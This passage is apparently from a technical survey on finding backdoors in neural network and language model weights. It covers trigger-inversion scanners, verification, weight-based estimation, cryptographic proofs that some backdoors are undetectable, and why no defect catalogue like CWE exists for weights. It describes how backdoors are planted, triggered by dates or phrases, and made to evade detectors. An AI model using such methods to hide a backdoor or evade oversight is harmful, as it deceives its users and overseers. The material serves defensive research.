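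For text, the Purdue team's tool PICCOLO replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those instead. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that end up with the highest probabilities. In tests on 3,839 language models, about half of them backdoored, its AUC was around 0.9.

For large language models, the same team built BAIT, which searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed malicious sentence learns to continue that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then continues with the same text almost regardless of the prompt. On 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. BAIT would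 probably have more trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways, because that backdoor has no fixed sentence to find.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as the models grew. The scores from individual rounds are less one-sided. Inversion clearly beat weight analysis in round 13 but did worse in round 11, where inversion's AUC was 0.86, and the two were about level in the last two malware rounds. The round with 7-billion-parameter language models supports their verdict more strongly, since BAIT and an SRI method both had an AUC of 1.00.

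The other advantage is that an analyst can test a recovered trigger by pasting the patch onto new images and checking whether the model mislabels them. In the test team's patch experiment, 73% of the most effective patches for a sign with a planted trigger caused the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of them looked like it. But people may not be able to recognize the trigger in a patch that fools the model. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers from recovered images by choosing among eight options. With images from a tool called FEUD, 92% recognized a clownfish, but only 5% recognized a wood-grain texture.

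Trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that makes only a small change to the input, and it can fail when several triggers lead to the same target. It also finds natural trojans, which are patches that work as triggers on clean models. In object detection, these can succeed more than half the time, while an imperfect copy of a real trigger often succeeds only 50–70% of the time, so the two are easy to confuse. The search can also be slow. Older scanners averaged 50 hours per object detection model, when TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN cut this to a few minutes by dropping unpromising candidates early.

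Running inversion on the models that weight analysis flags, as Reese and colleagues suggest, could remove most of the false alarms. If this second check caught 90% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would keep about 77 backdoored and 22 clean models from the 2,283 flagged in the example above, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. However, 126 clean models were each wrongly flagged by at least half of TrojAI's detectors, which suggests that different methods often make the same mistakes.

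### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Microsoft researchers published Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner for language models, in 2026. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce memorized text, which may include poisoned examples, and looks for recurring phrases. It then ranks these phrases by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model uses. The analyst doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behavior in advance.

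Khilar reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, and treats it as the standard that a weights-only method has to match. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, a much wider range than Khilar's or Bulut's. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies more.

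The approach is best suited to triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner, which tries 510 different ways of generating text from each model.

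### Weak backdoors

A backdoor can be useful to an attacker even if it often fails, for example when many people use the model or the trigger comes up repeatedly. TrojAI's official tests mostly excluded such backdoors. In round 15, on question answering, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. In round 19, on language models, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time.

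The test team later ran the detectors on models that had missed these cutoffs. In round 15, most of the weak backdoors scored only between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC. In round 19, the test team ran the best entries from four teams on 12 models in which every trigger succeeded less than 95% of the time. These entries all had an AUC of 1.0 on the official models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

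Twelve models are too few to measure each detector precisely, but a fall from perfect to near chance is unlikely to be random variation. The two rounds differ in task, model size and detection method, so it is unclear why only one set of detectors did worse. Still, a detector that scores perfectly on strong backdoors may do poorly on weaker ones.

### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers who know which detector they face have defeated it at little or no cost to their backdoors, as Khilar's own tests confirm.

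Code analyzers rarely face people trying to evade them. Clang's rule for unclosed files is public and still works, because programmers who forget to close a file aren't trying to hide the mistake. The same is true of the row-length rule for under-trained tokens, which looks for an accident of training. Most published detection rates for planted backdoors come from tests in which the attacker didn't try to evade the detector. A defender could keep a detector secret, but then nobody outside could check its error rates.

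## What can and cannot be proved from the weights

An attacker who knows how a statistical detector works can often evade it, but cannot evade a correct proof. Sound analyzers can prove some properties of code. For example, Das and colleagues proved that every call to a printing function in gcc writes to a valid, open file. Neural network verification is the equivalent for networks, and it uses the weights much as these analyzers use code.

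### Intervals through a small network

Most sound analyzers use *abstract interpretation*, which means running a program on descriptions of whole sets of values instead of on single values. The simplest description is an interval. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

*y* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) − ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the analyst wants to prove that *y* is never negative.

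1. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> lies in [0, 2], and the ReLU leaves that interval unchanged.
2. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> lies in [−1, 1], and the ReLU turns this into [0, 1].
3. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The result, [−1, 2], is sound because it contains every possible output, but the true range is [0, 2]. The output *y* equals 2*x*<sub>2</sub> when *x*<sub>1</sub> is the larger input and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> otherwise, so it is never negative. An output of −1 would require the first unit to be 0 and the second to be 1, but the first is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1. Interval analysis includes this impossible case because it does not track that the two units depend on the same inputs. The false alarm about gcc's `dump` flag had the same cause.

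Tighter methods keep some of these connections. One replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, so

*y* ≥ (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) − (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1)/2 ≥ −½.

This is better than −1 but still not enough. Other verifiers use *zonotopes*, which represent every value as a linear expression in shared variables, or *star sets*, which also allow linear constraints on those variables.

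Splitting the problem into two cases proves the exact bound, *y* ≥ 0. If *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is positive, the second ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if it is negative, the ReLU outputs 0. The network is linear in each case, so the linear bounds are exact. Dividing the inputs into 10,000 squares of side 0.01 and using plain intervals proves only that *y* ≥ −0.01.

Splitting on *k* undecided units can produce 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases, just as *k* conditions can in a program. This growth makes proofs about networks hard, even though a network always finishes running. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids the growth in the worst case.

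### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. The tool has to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or find an input that violates it. In a typical task, the property is that an image classifier keeps its answer when each pixel changes by up to a small amount.

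The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on a graphics card.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
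| ResNet for Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks, or 94%. The largest network has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter language model. That network's tasks varied in difficulty because some allowed a change to only one pixel and others to the whole image. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers are tiny but had the most undecided tasks in the table. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks. For most of their tasks, α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the network's answer.

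The code that implements a sound method can still have bugs. In the competition, tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and earn 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, but that benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most images with known violations. One longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output their proofs so that others can check them.

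Work on language models is less advanced. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token when the numbers representing its input change very slightly. The bounds include a safety factor chosen by experiment, so they are not strict proofs. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the observed errors in 450 test cases, but lowered the share of cases certified at one setting from 54% to 40%.

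### Proving that there is no backdoor

Every proof in the competition concerns a stated property and a stated region of inputs. For the sign reader, a verifier might prove that the network still classifies a photograph of a stop sign as "stop" if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The proof would be correct but would not rule out the backdoor, because pasting a yellow square onto the photograph changes some pixels by far more.

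Allowing any change within a small square doesn't solve the problem either. A well-chosen patch can cause many clean networks to misclassify a single photograph, so the property would often be false for them too. A backdoor differs because the same patch works on most images.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) formulates the property this way and combines abstract interpretation with random sampling. If some patch of a given size sends at least a share θ of all images to the target class, it works on all of *K* randomly chosen images with probability at least θ<sup>*K*</sup>. The analyst draws many sets of *K* images and tries to prove, for each set, that no single patch works on every image in it. With θ = 0.9 and *K* = 5, a working backdoor would make the proof impossible for at least 59% of the sets on average. If the verifier succeeds on 60 sets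 out of 100, such a backdoor is very unlikely.

The conclusion holds with statistical confidence, not certainty, and covers only patches of the stated size. Ruling out a trigger such as an Instagram filter or a phrase would require proving a different property. For a trigger that is a concept, such as computer science, it is hard to see how anyone could define the region of inputs to check.

### Estimating behavior without a proof

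An analyst might also settle for a good estimate of how often a network does something. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, tries to deduce such estimates from the weights instead.

A single neuron's average output is easy to calculate from its weights. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and the neuron computes ReLU(3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 4*x*<sub>2</sub>). The sum inside the ReLU is normal with a standard deviation of √(3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup>) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. An estimate made by averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

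Deeper layers are harder because the outputs of a ReLU no longer follow a normal distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the values in each layer by their *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The paper's algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, up to a chosen order, without running any inputs through the network.

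The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. With *n* neurons per layer, sampling needs about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs of *n*<sup>2</sup> operations each to reach a typical error of ε. The new method needs on the order of *n*/ε<sup>2</sup> operations in total if ε is at most about 1/*n*, so its advantage grows with the width of the network.

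In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. That many random runs would have a 1% chance of including the event at least once.

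Rare events motivate ARC's interest. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This is a backdoor triggered by a date, and random tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no planted behavior to find. ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another, using their estimates instead of samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees cover only random weights. When Hilton's team tested several methods on trained transformers of one to four layers, importance sampling gave the best results. This method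 runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare event more likely.

Depth is a problem even for random networks. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. ARC then launched a contest to find better methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that such estimates are difficult for trained networks "even for tiny models."

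The contest's first phase used networks of depth 32. According to a participant's survey from August 2026, *A technique census of Phase 1*, the advantage of ARC's third-order method over sampling fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The best published entries relied mainly on improved forms of sampling. The leading entries had errors about a hundred times smaller, but their methods were unpublished, so it is unclear whether they used sampling.

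An estimate can also be badly wrong for a particular network without any warning, because the theorem bounds the average error over random weights and an attacker's weights are not random. ARC's overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats this as a serious problem because most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This would allow someone to rewrite any program so that the code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If an attacker did this to a network, analyzing its weights alone would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms, which a buyer who receives only the finished model couldn't do.

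### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Under the standard definition, a backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing at telling whether a network was produced by an honest procedure or by one that adds the backdoor. Every efficient detector, including any not yet invented, would then have an AUC of almost exactly 0.5.

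In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results. The first covers any classifier, but assumes that analysts can run the model and cannot see its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor such that no efficient tester can find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. This rules out litmus patterns and every other fixed set of queries as a complete defense. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the backdoor.

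The second result covers analysts who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It concerns networks with two layers in which the first layer is random and training changes only the second. The attacker has to use the prescribed training method and data, but controls the random numbers. There are versions for two kinds of first layer, each with its own assumption:

- For random Fourier features, which apply a cosine to each random combination of the inputs, the assumption is that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Roughly, this means that no efficient method can distinguish normal random noise from noise with a hidden periodic pattern in one direction.
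- For random ReLU features, the assumption is that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Here the hidden pattern is a slightly larger variance in a direction that involves only a few coordinates.

Nobody has proved either assumption, though cryptographers and statisticians have good reasons to believe both. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, which is true of a detector meant to work on all classifiers. But the second result covers only a special kind of shallow network and leaves open whether an attacker can do the same to a ResNet or a language model.

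Later work has narrowed this gap. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues showed that backdoors can also be undetectable from the weights in pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind, *statistical* undetectability, for a class of deep feedforward networks. The honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing time would fail.

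If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, backdoored and honestly trained networks have almost the same distribution of weights. A network's behavior depends only on its weights and architecture, so honestly trained networks must nearly always have the same kind of weakness. Such a backdoor is close to a natural trojan, except that the attacker knows how to exploit it.

These limits also apply to finding triggers. An analyst who recovers a trigger can test it on the model, so any reliable method of recovering triggers would also detect backdoors. But a method that detects backdoors does not necessarily recover their triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. It is intended to prevent anyone but the attacker from activating the backdoor, even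 with full access to the weights. An analyst might still notice something unusual in them.

### Backdoors that arrive through the training data

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Someone who slips poisoned examples into another company's training data controls neither. Kaneko proves that this kind of attacker can't create the same imbalance of knowledge.

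Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. The attacker labels *m* examples according to *V*, and ordinary training turns them into a model whose backdoor fires on most triggered inputs and few others. Training has then learned *V* from *m* examples, so a defender with *m* labeled examples from the same source can run the same training and get a copy of the rule that is about as good. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 2% of others, the copy is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Conversely, if a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, no efficient attacker can install it by poisoning.

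Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and each attacker had a secret key. Under the easy rule, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. Under the hard rule, the trigger depended on a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. The table shows the accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

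| Rule | Attacker's backdoor | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the models were 82–87% accurate on their training examples, but nothing they learned carried over to new ones. With only 16 numbers, ordinary training fails on the rule, though another method might still solve it. For three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, average accuracy was 79–90% for the attacker and 80–88% for the defender.

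The theorem is of limited use for analyzing weights, because the defender in the proof never looks at the suspect model's weights. The defender succeeds by retraining on labeled examples, including triggered ones. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such examples. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists.

One experiment tested whether the examples could come from the model itself. The trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear in the prompt. PICCOLO, a trigger inversion tool, proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten the method mostly failed. The search was also given the exact response that the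 backdoor produces, which a real analyst may not know.

Khilar interprets the recovery of "ledger" from a fine-tuned model's weights as an example of Kaneko's claim. The recovery goes further in that it required no triggered examples, but it produced only one token of the trigger, and the models were small.

Kaneko's theorem covers an outsider who can only contribute mislabeled data. It does not cover someone who uploads a finished model to a public collection, because that person could have edited the weights or chosen the random numbers. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimized to carry information about a secret key.

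In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2025), Christiano and colleagues studied an attacker with more freedom, who directly chooses a backdoored function from some class. The defender has to recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input. According to Kaneko's summary, the defender can succeed efficiently whenever the class is efficiently learnable, but no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably sized programs, written as logic circuits, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

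Learnability is sufficient for a defense but not necessary. Christiano and colleagues found a defense for decision trees that is easier than learning the tree. The defender examines the tree's structure and doesn't need to test it on other inputs, so this is a rare theorem showing that it can help to examine a model's structure. Large neural networks are much more flexible than decision trees, and nobody has a comparable theorem for them.

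### Accidental and hidden flaws

Rice's theorem and the cryptographic results both rule out a perfect detector, but Rice's theorem needs no unproved assumption and holds however long the analyzer runs. Most of the cryptographic results assume that some problem is hard, and they limit only detectors that finish in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, a detector could in principle try every input, because a finite network has finitely many possible inputs.

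In one respect, the cryptographic results limit an analyst more than Rice's theorem does. The programs on which Rice's theorem says an analyzer must fail may be strange ones that nobody would write, whereas an attacker can produce a network with an undetectable backdoor on demand. Every efficient detector does little better than guess on such networks.

If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, an attacker could also use it to hide malicious code in ordinary software from any static analyzer. Analyzers are still useful despite this possibility, because most of the bugs they look for are accidents.

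Neither limit rules out finding accidental defects in a network, such as under-trained tokens. But the theorems don't guarantee that other accidental defects are as easy to find, and a natural trojan may leave no simple trace. A scanner for accidental defects can therefore be useful even if it misses every carefully hidden backdoor, but a clean result is not evidence that a capable attacker hasn't planted one.

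## Why no shared list of weight-level defects exists

A scanner for accidental defects needs a list of defects to look for. For software, MITRE publishes such a list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Each numbered entry describes one kind of mistake and suggests ways to find and prevent it. Nobody has produced a comparable list for the weights of neural networks.

### From individual flaws to kinds of mistake

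MITRE also runs an older list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), begun in 1999. A CVE record covers one flaw in one product, such as a way to break into a particular version of a web server, while a CWE entry covers the kind of mistake behind many such flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how CWE combined earlier attempts to sort known vulnerabilities, including PLOVER, a list of examples that Steve Christey of MITRE compiled in 2005. Cisco dates CWE to 2006, so its makers had about seven years of CVE records to generalize from.

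CWE arranges its weaknesses in four main levels. The last row of this table gives the weakness in the function `save`, which can return without closing its file. Each row above it is more general.

| Level | CWE entry |
|---|---|
| Pillar | 664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime |
| Class | 404, Improper Resource Shutdown or Release |
| Base | 772, Missing Release of Resource after Effective Lifetime |
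| Variant | 775, Missing Release of File Descriptor or Handle after Effective Lifetime |

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines the levels. A pillar describes a weakness in the most abstract terms. A class is still very abstract and usually applies to any language or technology. A base weakness is specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent it, and a variant usually concerns one language or technology.

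A full entry starts with a sentence or two on what the product does wrong. It then covers the likely consequences, when in development the mistake arises, the technologies it affects, the remedies, and the detection methods, often rated for effectiveness. Many entries show faulty code next to a corrected version, and some cite CVE records as real cases.

Many code analyzers attach CWE numbers to their warnings, so users can compare results from different tools. Bhuiyan and colleagues used the same numbers to sort the weaknesses they found in machine-learning projects. CWE numbers also link individual flaws to their causes. Cattell and colleagues write that a complete entry in the US National Vulnerability Database should name the affected product, the type of weakness from CWE, and a severity score. MITRE can then work out which types of mistake do the most harm. It used 39,080 CVE records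 to rank the most dangerous weaknesses of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's code on to other users' browsers, ranked first.

### CWE's AI entries

Version 4.20 of CWE, from April 2026, has 944 weaknesses, and MITRE lists 17 of them as relevant to AI products. Thirteen of the 17 are ordinary software weaknesses that also occur in AI products, such as Deserialization of Untrusted Data (CWE-502), which covers loading a pickle file from an untrusted source. The other four appear in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*.

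| CWE entry | What the product does wrong | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|
| 1039 | It fails to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool its recognition system | Design and training |
| 1426 | It uses a generative model's output without checking it properly | Code around the model |
| 1427 | It builds prompts in which the model can't tell a user's text from the developer's instructions | Code that writes the prompt |
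| 1434 | It runs a generative model with settings that cause too many errors | Configuration |

None of the four entries describes a pattern in weights. Entry 1039, MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, comes closest because it concerns a property of the trained model. It mentions weights only in a suggested remedy, which is to remove those that contribute little to the task. To detect the weakness, MITRE recommends looking for sudden drops in accuracy, checking whether inputs resemble the training data, and comparing the answers of several models. The entry is a class with no base weaknesses below it. MITRE says this part of the catalogue lacks detail, possibly because security researchers have done too little work on classification.

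MITRE traces part of the problem in entry 1427 to the model. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry, explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot tell which ones are malicious. But this is true of language models in general, so a scan of the weights could not separate models that have the problem from models that don't.

MITRE's entry 1434, *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters*, covers numbers that anyone can read without running the model. In its example, a coding assistant's configuration file sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1.5 instead of the default of 1. This makes the assistant more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malware under a name that the assistant often invents. Yet both of the entry's detection methods require running the model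 with different settings, and MITRE notes that nobody can determine the best temperature in advance. An analyst who reads weights has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they can see every value but seldom know which ones would be wrong.

MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announced a new version of CWE on October 28, with 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. Its format can record phases of AI development, and entry 1434 now lists fine-tuning as one of the phases to which a remedy applies. MITRE's comparison of the two versions shows that the group of AI-specific weaknesses still has the same four members.

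MITRE acknowledges that the coverage is thin. In a note on version 4.20, it writes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. Prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, can exploit several different mistakes. The 2024 text of MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* refers most cases to Command Injection (77), but to Code Injection (94) if a program executes the model's output directly. Data poisoning is also an attack. The weakness it exploits might be the developer's failure to check the training data, but one could also argue that the weakness is in the resulting weights.

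### Attacks, risks and training faults

Other lists cover AI security in more detail than CWE, but they classify attacks rather than defects. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, from gathering information about a model to poisoning its training data. NIST's report AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning by criteria such as the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, and whether the attack happens during or after training. Both treat backdoors as something an attacker does, so an analyst who finds a strange row in a weight matrix can't look it up in either.

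OWASP, a software security nonprofit, ranks the main risks of applications built on large language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three for 2026 as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs. Data and model poisoning is one of the other seven. A company can use this list to plan its defenses, but a heading like "data and model poisoning" does not describe what poisoned weights look like.

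Humbatova and colleagues came closer to a list of defects in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), which draws on bug reports, programmers' questions and interviews. Their categories include a badly chosen loss function, an unsuitable learning rate and data in the wrong shape. These are faults in the training program or the data, and some must affect the weights. If the learning rate is far too low, for example, the weights will stay close to their random starting values. A catalogue of weight-level defects could start from such a list and record what each fault does to the finished network.

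### Behavior, form and layout

The gap may exist because people define a network's defects by what the network does. The sign reader has a backdoor because it misreads stop signs with a yellow square, whatever its weights look like. The leak in `save` seems different, since anyone can see in the code that one path calls `fopen` but not `fclose`.

However, CWE also defines weaknesses by behavior. In the same note on version 4.20, MITRE says it characterizes most of them as potentially insecure behavior, whether that behavior comes from the design, code, configuration or data. For example, entry 775 covers failing to release a file, which programs can do in many ways. CWE also has entries for deliberately planted behavior, including Embedded Malicious Code (506) and Logic/Time Bomb (511).

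Weights mostly lack the dependable connection between form and behavior that code has. The C language definition determines what each line does, so a rule about a program's text can also be a rule about its behavior. For weights, researchers have worked out such a connection in only a few places, such as the embedding row of a token that never appeared in training. An entry in a shared list could therefore describe a defect by its behavior, but often could not include a way to recognize it in the weights.

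Permutation symmetry is another obstacle. Reordering the neurons in a middle layer doesn't change what the network computes, so an entry in a shared list can't identify a defect by a fixed position in that layer. Programmers can also rename every variable and reorder most functions without changing what the program does, but analyzers still work because names like `fopen` have to stay the same.

Networks also have fixed reference points in their first and last layers. Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to a particular token, and each row of the last layer belongs to a particular class. Nobody can reorder these rows without changing the tokenizer or the list of classes. The row-length rule and the last-layer rule both apply there, and Bulut's most informative table describes the last layer's effect on tokens. Even for the middle layers, a list entry could refer to singular values or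 other properties that don't depend on the order of the neurons. Symmetry helps explain why there are few stated patterns for the middle of a network, but it doesn't explain why there is no list.

### What researchers have studied

Most research on finding defects in weights is about backdoors, partly because researchers can plant them. They then know which models have a backdoor, and can use those models to train and test a detector. Accidental defects come without labels, and researchers have to discover each kind before they can collect examples. A catalogue with a single broad entry for backdoors would be of little use.

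Some work covers defects other than backdoors. Land and Bartolo studied under-trained tokens, WeightWatcher checks for badly trained layers, and Kabra and colleagues trained their weight reader on ten kinds of harmless fault, including dead neurons. Those ten faults are already a short list, though the researchers chose them to train a model, not to catalogue what goes wrong in practice. Backdoors also come in many kinds, so research on them could have produced several entries. There is enough material to begin a list, but the people who have it work on different problems and have had little need for common names.

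In 2024, MITRE gave a similar explanation for the state of knowledge about AI weaknesses in general. It wrote that early research on a new technology usually focuses on attacks, their effects and possible defenses rather than root causes, and that there might not be enough detailed real-world examples to reveal patterns.

Even when a detector works well, it can be hard to describe what it has learned. The linear method of Huster and colleagues multiplies 1,000 selected weights by 1,000 coefficients. They could publish the numbers, but these would apply to only one architecture and wouldn't show a developer what mistake to avoid.

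An entry doesn't have to contain the detector, though. CWE's detection field names a type of method and often rates it. Entry 1434 lists "Automated Dynamic Analysis", rated "Moderate", and MITRE could list a trained classifier the same way. A one-word rating would be harder to choose, because a classifier like the one in *PEFTGuard* can be nearly perfect on familiar attacks but little better than guessing on new ones.

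### Repair by retraining

Cattell and colleagues point out that a software vulnerability usually has clear steps for repair, while fixing a model can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. This makes an entry in a list of model defects less useful. A programmer who learns that `save` never closes its file (CWE-775) can add a call to `fclose` within a minute, whereas the owner of a backdoored model may have to train a new one and may not have the data to do it.

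Of all the explanations, this one accounts for the least, because CWE includes many weaknesses that nobody can fix by editing a line of code. Entry 1248, Semiconductor Defects in Hardware Logic with Security-Sensitive Implications, concerns physical faults in chips. The remedies in entry 1039 include adversarial training, which usually means training the model again. And not all defects in weights require retraining, since *GlitchPatch* repaired most glitch tokens without changing the model.

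The shortage of collected examples is probably the main reason no shared list exists. The other obstacles make some entries hard to write, but they would not have stopped someone from listing the few defects that are already well understood. CWE's makers could sort vulnerabilities because CVE had been recording them for years. The security community has not agreed that such records should exist for models.

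### Whether a model can have a CVE record

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models and the software to run them, argues against the idea in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. Most proposals for such records, it writes, fall into three groups:

- **Bugs in the software that loads or serves a model.** NVIDIA would give the CVE record to that software.
- **Supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights or poisoned datasets.** NVIDIA would leave these to checks on where models and data come from.
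- **Statistical properties, such as memorizing training data or being open to adversarial examples.** NVIDIA does not count these as vulnerabilities and expects the makers of applications to limit the damage.

NVIDIA proposes two tests for a record. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that a record would help its users fix it. NVIDIA says almost all proposed records fail both tests. The company compares a model to a database that an attacker queries through a badly written website. The database answers the queries as designed, so the flaw is in the website.

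NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that an attacker has deliberately poisoned. Such models are also the main subject of research on reading weights. The poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact", and a CVE record may be justified. Even then, NVIDIA thinks supply-chain measures are often the better answer.

Cattell and colleagues agree with much of this. In an earlier version of their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), they also say ordinary bugs in the surrounding software should go through the CVE process. They counted only two CVE records for machine-learning systems at the time. One was for Proofpoint's email filter, whose scores an outsider could use to copy the model. A method of evading Cylance's malware detector received a notice from CERT, a computer security organization, but no CVE record.

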